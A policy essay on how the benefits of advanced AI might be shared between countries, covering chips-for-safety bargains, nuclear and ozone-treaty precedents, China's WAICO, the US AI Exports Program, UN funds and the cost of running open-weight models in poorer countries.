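But the stake would cost tens of billions of dollars, which Norway's government could easily afford and Malawi's could not. Open investment would therefore spread the gains mostly among rich countries and people, unless somebody bought shares for the poor.

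It could also give China a stake in American success if Washington let Chinese investors buy in. But Beijing would have to believe that the United States would respect those investors' rights in a crisis. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and China would expect similar treatment in a war over Taiwan.

### Joint laboratories and shared compute

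Governments could also build AI together. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that more than 20 countries fund. The members would own the models, so they would not have to rely on a company or a rival country to share them.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a laboratory set up by treaty, with a formal mechanism to distribute its benefits equitably among the members. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, which could develop or buy models and adapt them for people whom commercial developers neglect. A cheaper option is for countries to share a pool of compute and agree on which developers may use it.

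A joint laboratory would have to balance openness against security. MAGIC's staff would come from many countries but would need security checks, since one spy could steal the model. CERN avoids most of this problem because it publishes its research, which has little direct military use. In a US-China laboratory, each government would suspect the other's scientists of reporting home.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a project run by the United States, its allies and private companies. It argues that this could be more legitimate and peaceful than one led by a single state or by big technology companies. The allies would trust each other more easily, but Beijing might reasonably see the project as an alliance against China.

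### Chips in return for safety

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain in which member countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from non-members. The countries that gained most from AI would pay, and recipients could choose among benefits such as cheap access to models, computing capacity or cash.

A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier chips and software. This is a serious threat because, by O'Keefe's figures, the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. The 2025 paper on an "NPT for AI" proposes a similar rule: a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation.

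The threat of expulsion would work much better against Brazil than against China. O'Keefe acknowledges that China would seriously weaken the agreement if it developed its own chip supply and stayed outside. He leaves open whether to admit China. If China did join, its own chipmakers would make expulsion a weaker punishment every year.

### Would sharing make a safety agreement easier?

A country has less reason to race if it gains from its rival's success. "Racing to the Precipice," by Armstrong et al., models a race in which lower enmity lets the leader take more precautions. An example with invented numbers shows how a deal could help both sides.

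Suppose the first country to build very powerful AI wins a prize worth 100. The United States has an 80 percent chance of winning and China has a 20 percent chance. Because both are rushing, the winner's AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. On average, the race is worth 64 to the United States and 16 to China.

Suppose China agrees to hold back in return for a quarter of the prize. The United States can then take more care, which lowers the chance of disaster to 5 percent. The deal is worth about 71 to the United States and 24 to China, so both are better off than if they raced.

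But China gets nothing if the United States wins and then refuses to pay. It should accept the deal only if its confidence in being paid is higher than

16 / 23.75 ≈ 67%

The United States could make up for some of China's distrust by offering a larger share of the prize. It could offer at most about a third without doing worse than in a race, and China would still need to be at least 52 percent sure of getting that share.

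The United States and China are also competing for military advantage, and a payment from the country that gains it would not protect the other. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might still share some benefits with its rivals to reassure them that it would respect their basic economic and security interests. This reassurance would be more convincing alongside limits on military AI.

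Sharing the technology itself could make a race worse. If the leading country gives away some of its AI, a country that is behind might decide it can win and join a race it would otherwise have avoided. Rivals can more safely share tools that only reduce danger. For example, the United States already gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in space to prevent satellite collisions.

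Sharing the benefits of AI is more likely to win cooperation from countries that are not at the frontier. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes it as an incentive for them to sign a treaty, and says it may also appeal to leading countries that want to sell more AI abroad. Even if the US and China agreed to limits, companies could move their data centres to countries that have none. Paying those countries to adopt the same rules could be much cheaper than trying to force them.

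### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the best-known agreement to exchange benefits for restraint. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of help with it. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, although India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

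The treaty is encouraging because Washington and Moscow both supported it during the Cold War. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points out that American and Soviet suppliers competed to sell nuclear power to developing countries while their governments signed arms control agreements. The United States and China could likewise compete to sell AI and still agree on safety.

It is hard to tell how much the promised benefits contributed to the treaty's success, because many countries had other reasons not to build nuclear weapons. The weapons were expensive, and some countries, including West Germany and Japan, had American protection.

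The treaty also let the superpowers keep their weapons. A US-China agreement on AI would have to restrain the two leading countries themselves, and sharing benefits with poorer countries would do little to achieve that. The technologies also differ, because ordinary reactor fuel needs much more enrichment before anyone can use it in a bomb, whereas the same AI model might help design both a vaccine and a biological weapon. O'Keefe adds that AI has many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so a country that cannot get chips loses much more than one that cannot get the uranium.

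Many people in poorer countries are disappointed with what they received from the IAEA's sharing programmes. O'Keefe notes that some feel the programmes fell far short of their aims, and Dennis and colleagues say the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear countries has become more contentious over time. Governments that remember this will probably want some of the benefits from an AI treaty before they give anything up.

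### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, many of them once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1990 its members agreed to create a fund through which richer countries pay poorer ones' extra costs of switching to safer chemicals. China and India joined soon afterwards. Every member of the UN has now ratified the protocol, and the world has stopped making nearly all of the chemicals it originally covered.

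An AI agreement could copy the ozone fund by paying countries the extra cost of following the rules, which negotiators can calculate. For example, Kenya could claim the cost of training AI inspectors and checking who rents its data centres. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the ozone fund, so donors cannot set the terms by themselves. Members of the ozone agreement also restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made joining more attractive.

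But giving up the chemicals was much easier than giving up frontier AI would be. Companies had developed substitutes that worked just as well in refrigerators, and some of the largest producers could profit from selling them. A government that wants the most powerful AI has no safe alternative of equal power. Cheating on an AI treaty might also give a country a military advantage, which is a greater temptation than the money a factory could earn by cheating on the protocol.

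Other countries would also expect China to pay under an AI agreement, whereas it has been the ozone fund's largest recipient. The ozone fund is therefore a good model for bringing poorer countries into an agreement that the US and China have already made, but it is much less helpful for getting those two to make one.

### Could sharing spread dangerous abilities?

Sharing powerful AI gives more people the means to misuse it. Something similar happened with nuclear technology in 1974, when India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Sharing resources could also add developers to the race.

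The risk of sharing AI depends on what is shared. A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, but a company that provides access to its model can cut off a customer who uses it to plan an attack. Cloud providers can check whether a customer is using shared compute to train a risky model. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet infrastructure and specialised tools for health care and farming, which would help people without adding much risk.

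Controls that make it safer for a country to share AI can also make it riskier for the recipient to depend on it. If a country ran its hospitals and tax office on a subsidised American model, Washington could threaten to turn the model off unless the country voted with it at the UN. O'Keefe wants to prevent the opposite problem, in which a country receives chips and model weights, then leaves the agreement and keeps them. He thinks that empowering recipients while protecting the agreement against countries that leave may be crucial to making his plan work.

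As a compromise, an independent panel could decide when to withdraw a benefit. The panel could act only if a country broke the safety rules, and it would have to give notice except in an emergency. The country would still depend on others for the benefit, but it could not suddenly lose its hospital software over an unrelated political dispute.

### Would the winner keep its promise?

OpenAI has already gone back on one promise of this kind. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. The cap later made it harder to attract investors, and OpenAI removed it when it reorganised in October 2025, before it had made any profit to share. The nonprofit received about a quarter of the company's shares, which could still fund a great deal of charity.

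A Windfall Clause would be harder to escape, because the organization owed the money could sue. But the courts would have to enforce the clause, and a company earning several percent of the world's output would have enormous influence over its government. Promises between countries are even weaker, since no court can force the United States or China to pay.

The best protection is to start paying early. The Windfall Clause has a 1 percent band partly for this reason. If the company in the example failed to pay its $1.35 billion, everyone would know long before it owed $1 trillion. Governments could also place shares with a trustee at the start, in a country that both sides trust, instead of promising cash later.

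A country is also more likely to keep paying while it needs something from the others. The United States needs Chinese rare earths and Dutch chipmaking machines, and China needs foreign memory chips. If very advanced AI let the winning country make everything for itself, that country would lose this reason to keep its promise in the case where the most money was at stake.

### What if two countries make the deal?

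A US-China deal could make the world safer and still leave other countries with very few of AI's benefits. The two governments might agree to restrict chips and powerful models everywhere, while keeping most of the profits at home. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading countries could block technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then offer to ease the restrictions in return for concessions.

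Most countries have had little say so far in how AI is governed. According to the UN advisory body, 118 countries had joined none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI's current path could exclude billions of people from its benefits, especially in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) notes that the US-China rivalry significantly influences how the benefits of AI spread. The rivalry can give smaller countries some bargaining power. Washington and Beijing are both looking for partners, Beijing partly through its new organisation, WAICO, so a country can compare their offers and ask each for more. A deal between Washington and Beijing could end that competition.

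The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but other countries won promises on peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament. The Netherlands and South Korea could bargain in the same way over AI, because the United States and China both want Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips. Malawi and Laos have no such leverage, so they would need guaranteed seats on whatever body distributes the benefits, like the seats that poorer countries have on the committee of the Montreal Protocol's ozone fund.

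## Who is sharing AI with other countries today, and on what terms?

China and the United States both offer AI to other countries, but neither has accepted a binding duty to share it. Chinese companies give away model weights. The Chinese government offers a small number of training places and has founded WAICO, which was still being set up in November 2026. The United States mainly sells complete systems, subject to its export controls. The UN has passed two resolutions in favour of sharing, but its proposed fund still needs donors. Free weights have probably reached more countries than any government scheme, though a country needs computers, electricity and skilled people to make full use of them.

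### How unequal is access?

Microsoft estimated that about one person in six worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The figure was 24.7 percent of working-age people in richer countries and 14.1 percent in poorer ones. The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate at 64 percent, followed by Singapore at 61 percent, compared with 28 percent in the United States. Microsoft starts from data on its own products and adjusts for other devices, so its estimates are probably least reliable where most people use only a phone.

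Compute is even less evenly spread. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. Yao, Jiang and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai find that data and models are also concentrated in a few countries, and that developing countries face high costs to get access.

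Many places lack more basic things. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, and only 36 percent of Africans used the internet in 2025.

### What WAICO's members have signed

WAICO's founders signed its agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, lists 29 founders and eight countries that signed soon afterwards:

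| Region | Signed on July 16 | Signed later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asia (including Russia) | China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, Myanmar, Uzbekistan, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Cambodia, Tajikistan, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Oman | Vietnam, Iran, Brunei |
| Africa | Ethiopia, South Africa, Kenya, Algeria, Mozambique, Cameroon, Zambia, Senegal, Congo (Brazzaville), Lesotho | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua | Dominica |
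| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). SESEC's list does not include India, Nigeria, Mexico or any member of the G7 or the European Union.

According to the legal scholar Magliveras's (2026) analysis of the agreement, WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, helping members build their skills, coordinating rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. None of the functions he lists requires a member to provide chips, models or money to another. Members must contribute to WAICO's budget every year, and a country that leaves must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes.

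A Council of all the members takes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council needs two-thirds of the members present and must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. Assuming one vote per country, the minimum numbers are:

| Members | Must attend | Votes needed if only that many attend and all vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
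| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Under these rules China has no veto. At a meeting of 26 members, it would need eight allies to block a decision. Its influence will come from hosting the organisation, proposing most of the work and possibly paying for much of it. Members' contributions will follow the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, which has a special class for the least developed countries. WAICO can also take money from companies, individuals and other outside donors if the Council approves and the gift does not distort its purposes, so Chinese cloud companies could help fund an organisation that finds them customers.

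The WAICO agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and three days later the foreign ministry said China was the first to do so. That left two more to go. Magliveras warns that an organisation with only three members would be close to a bilateral arrangement, and that WAICO's future will be in doubt if few other countries follow.

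WAICO's safety role is vague. One of its purposes is to address AI risks together, but the functions Magliveras describes do not include testing models or inspecting developers. He thinks WAICO could eventually produce binding rules without a new treaty, which the UN would find hard to ignore. For now, it seems to be putting safety rules second. When China proposed WAICO in 2025, a foreign ministry official said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business's *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. By November 2026, the ministry was instead stressing practical cooperation and training for poorer countries.

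### China's training places and action plans

President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. An equal split of those 1,000 places a year would give 27 to each of WAICO's 37 other members, or fewer than eight to each of the more than 130 developing countries in the UN's Group of 77. Eight well-chosen officials could help a small country write its first AI rules, but they would be too few to staff an AI industry.

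Xi also promised 30 countries access to a Chinese AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather (Fortune, 2026). This may be the most useful part of the offer for very poor countries, because storm warnings can save lives even where there are no AI developers. It is also easy to check whether each country has received access.

The action plans are harder to check. China's 2024 plan for AI capacity-building covered infrastructure, industry, training, data and security, according to Global Times (2025). China said then that it would hold ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. World Internet Conference (2026), a Chinese-led body, reports only that China has hosted "several" workshops, so it's unclear whether China kept that promise. Another plan followed in July 2025. The latest, from July 2026, calls for greater access to high-quality data and "more inclusive"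 computing services, according to China's State Council (2026), but "more inclusive" is too vague to check. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) describes the plan as "unmistakably" WAICO's to-do list, although the plan doesn't mention WAICO.

China is also looking for customers. The Shanghai conference where Xi made these promises produced $3 billion in intended purchases, according to China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). Selling useful products to poorer countries isn't wrong, but it makes the value of the aid harder to judge, because an engineer who learns on Chinese tools will probably recommend them at home.

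*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) argues that Beijing is moving beyond infrastructure and technical standards and now wants to reshape the norms and institutions that govern AI. American critics worry about the commercial effects. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that the spread of China's approach would make exporting easier for Chinese companies and raise costs for American ones. That could well happen, but even if American companies lose out, Kenya might benefit from a lower price.

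In his speech, Xi also complained about American restrictions. He urged countries to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI, according to Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026). But three months later China proposed its own export controls, which could limit what it shares with the countries it has promised to help, depending on how Beijing applies them.

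### What American buyers receive and accept

American policy has moved from aid towards sales. In September 2024, the Biden administration and eight American companies promised more than $100 million to help developing countries with AI access, skills and data. Lu and Winter-Levy (2025) then argued in *The Other AI Race* that US foreign policy should include promoting American AI exports to poorer countries. Two days after they published it, on July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the order that created the American AI Exports Program. One of its stated aims is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

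Under the order, groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages to sell abroad. Each package must include:

- chips and servers, with the storage, networking and cloud services they need
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security for the models and systems
- applications for particular uses, such as health care, education or farming

The companies must say which countries they are targeting and who would build, own and operate the data centres. If the government gives a package priority, it can support the sale with loans, guarantees, investment or insurance against political risk. A package could be very useful to a country with money but few engineers, because it would get a working system rather than separate parts. But no country has a right to a package under the order, and companies have little reason to propose one for a country that can't pay.

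Every package must comply with US export controls. Deals in the Gulf show what that can involve. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, around the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. The Emirates also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as the ones it was getting, which few African governments could afford to do.

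A buyer of US chips gets much better chips than China could sell it, but Washington keeps some control over how the buyer uses them and whether it can get more. The rules can also change after a country has made its plans. Of the five countries whose companies need licences under the US chip rule of November 2026, three (Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia) are founding members of WAICO. There is no evidence that Washington chose them for that reason, but their governments could easily suspect it.

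These conditions guard against chip smuggling and model theft, which has some safety value because a stolen frontier model could be dangerous no matter who has it. But the order does not require buyers to test models for dangerous abilities or report accidents.

The United States has also started to offer some training. In February 2026 it announced the Tech Corps, a Peace Corps program that will send volunteers with technical skills to help countries use American AI.

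### Two resolutions and a fund without money

In 2024 the US and Chinese governments agreed in principle on sharing AI. The UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution in March on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and a Chinese one in July on helping countries build up their AI capacity. Both passed without a vote, and each country co-sponsored the other's text. The American resolution has more on human rights and safeguards, while the Chinese one has more on training and a non-discriminatory business environment. Both are non-binding and urge richer countries to help poorer ones.

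In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance. Iraq's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said at the time that poorer countries would benefit from AI only under a fair international framework that secured their access to it (Pan, 2025, *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制*). But the new bodies have no chips or money to distribute.

The UN's advisory body on AI recommended a global AI fund in 2024. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion in voluntary contributions. Nvidia earns that much profit in a little over four days. In a declaration in Kigali in April 2025, African governments called for a $60 billion African AI fund, with money from public, private and charitable sources.

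The UN has had more success with training, which costs less. It supports a Global AI Capacity Development Network, whose member institutions described their progress at a forum held by Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. Alibaba's cloud business helped organise the forum, so even this UN effort has a link to a company that sells AI.

### What a country gains from free weights

At a UN meeting in July 2026, China described its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality in AI, while the United States warned against heavy regulation, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China has a good case, because a hospital in Zambia can run an open-weight model on its own computers, keep patients' records in the country and adapt the model to its work. No foreign government can switch the model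 off. A ChatGPT subscription or an American package would give the hospital less control.

Running a large model is not free, though. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. The cost of running it on Nvidia's H100 chips can be worked out roughly:

1. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 671 gigabytes.
2. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill more than eight chips. Servers usually hold eight, so the hospital would need two servers, or 16 chips, which also leaves room for users' questions.
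3. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. With cooling they draw around 26 kilowatts. Over a year that is about 228,000 kilowatt-hours, more than a thousand Kenyans use on average.
5. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $34,000 a year.

A ministry could afford this and share the system among many hospitals, but a single rural clinic could not. The ministry would also need reliable power and engineers to maintain the system. Smaller open models can run on a laptop or phone, which suits a clinic with poor internet, but they contain less knowledge and make more mistakes.

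Language is another obstacle. Models learn mostly from text on the internet, which contains little in most African languages. They also process text in small pieces called tokens, and the same sentence can take several times as many tokens in Amharic or Burmese as in English. More tokens require more computing, so people who speak these languages often pay more for worse results.

Open weights let countries begin adapting foreign models to their own languages and cultures. In February 2026 a Chilean-led group launched Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America built on Meta's open-weight Llama for only about $550,000. Its developers argue that foreign models know too little about the region's history and culture. Singapore's government-backed SEA-LION project also adapted an open model, Alibaba's Qwen, for the languages of Southeast Asia. Neither group could have trained a comparable model from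 scratch for $550,000. But both depend on foreign companies continuing to publish good models, which those companies could stop doing at any time.

The recipient also takes over responsibility for safety, because the developer can't recall the weights and any user can remove the safeguards. Chinese developers must follow their government's rules on political content, so a school in Nairobi that uses a Chinese model might get Beijing's view of Taiwan. Engineers can remove much of this bias with further training, but a school may not have engineers to do it.

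### The terms side by side

| Scheme | Cost to the recipient | Who controls it | Risk of dependence | Safety conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WAICO | Yearly contributions | Members vote, and China hosts | Chinese standards and suppliers | A general aim, with no known testing duty |
| Chinese training and weather system | Little or nothing | China chooses what to offer | Low for training, higher for the weather system | None announced |
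| American AI Exports Program | Commercial prices, perhaps with subsidised finance | Companies and the US government | High, for chips, cloud services and updates | Export controls and security against theft |
| UN network and proposed fund | Little or nothing | Member institutions and donors | Low, but donors can stop giving | None binding |
| Open weights | Free to download, expensive to run at scale | The recipient | Low for the model, high for chips | Mostly left to the user |

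Every scheme has weaknesses. Open weights give a country the most control but the weakest protection against misuse. American packages come with the best hardware and the most conditions. The UN fund would probably suit the poorest countries best, because it could pay for electricity, data and training without favouring one country's companies.

### More choice or two blocs?

Many developing countries welcome China's interest. At the Shanghai conference, Kazakhstan's President Tokayev said WAICO could become a leading institution in the future of AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Hasan Muhammad, a columnist in Karachi, wrote in *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance*, published on a Chinese state website, that unilateral governance was giving way to "something more representative". Writers outside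 Chinese media also see the appeal. India has not joined WAICO, but *China’s AI strategy is built for the world beyond America*, published by the Indian site Policy Circle, called China's offer "well matched" to developing countries' complaints.

Cameroon is a founding member of WAICO. Its telecommunications minister, Minette Libom Li Likeng, told a conference in Shanghai that AI governance must not marginalise developing countries and must be "genuinely multilateral", according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. WAICO's first budget and first disputed vote will show how far it meets that standard.

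The two powers' organisations are starting to look like blocs. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things that AI depends on. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed first, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India had joined by February 2026. None of these countries is on SESEC's list of WAICO members.

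The technology itself is much more mixed. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and builds on a Chinese model. Kazakhstan announced a deal for up to $2 billion of Nvidia chips in November 2025, eight months before its AI minister signed the WAICO agreement. Countries like these have gained from the competition because they can take chips from one side and models from the other. They could lose that freedom if Washington required buyers of its chips to avoid Chinese models, as it made G42 give up Chinese equipment, or if Beijing used its new export controls to reward friendly countries.

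Competition between the US and China has done less for countries that neither of them needs. Those countries have received free model weights, a few training places and perhaps a weather-forecasting system. These are real gains, but the chips and power plants have mostly gone to countries that could pay for them.
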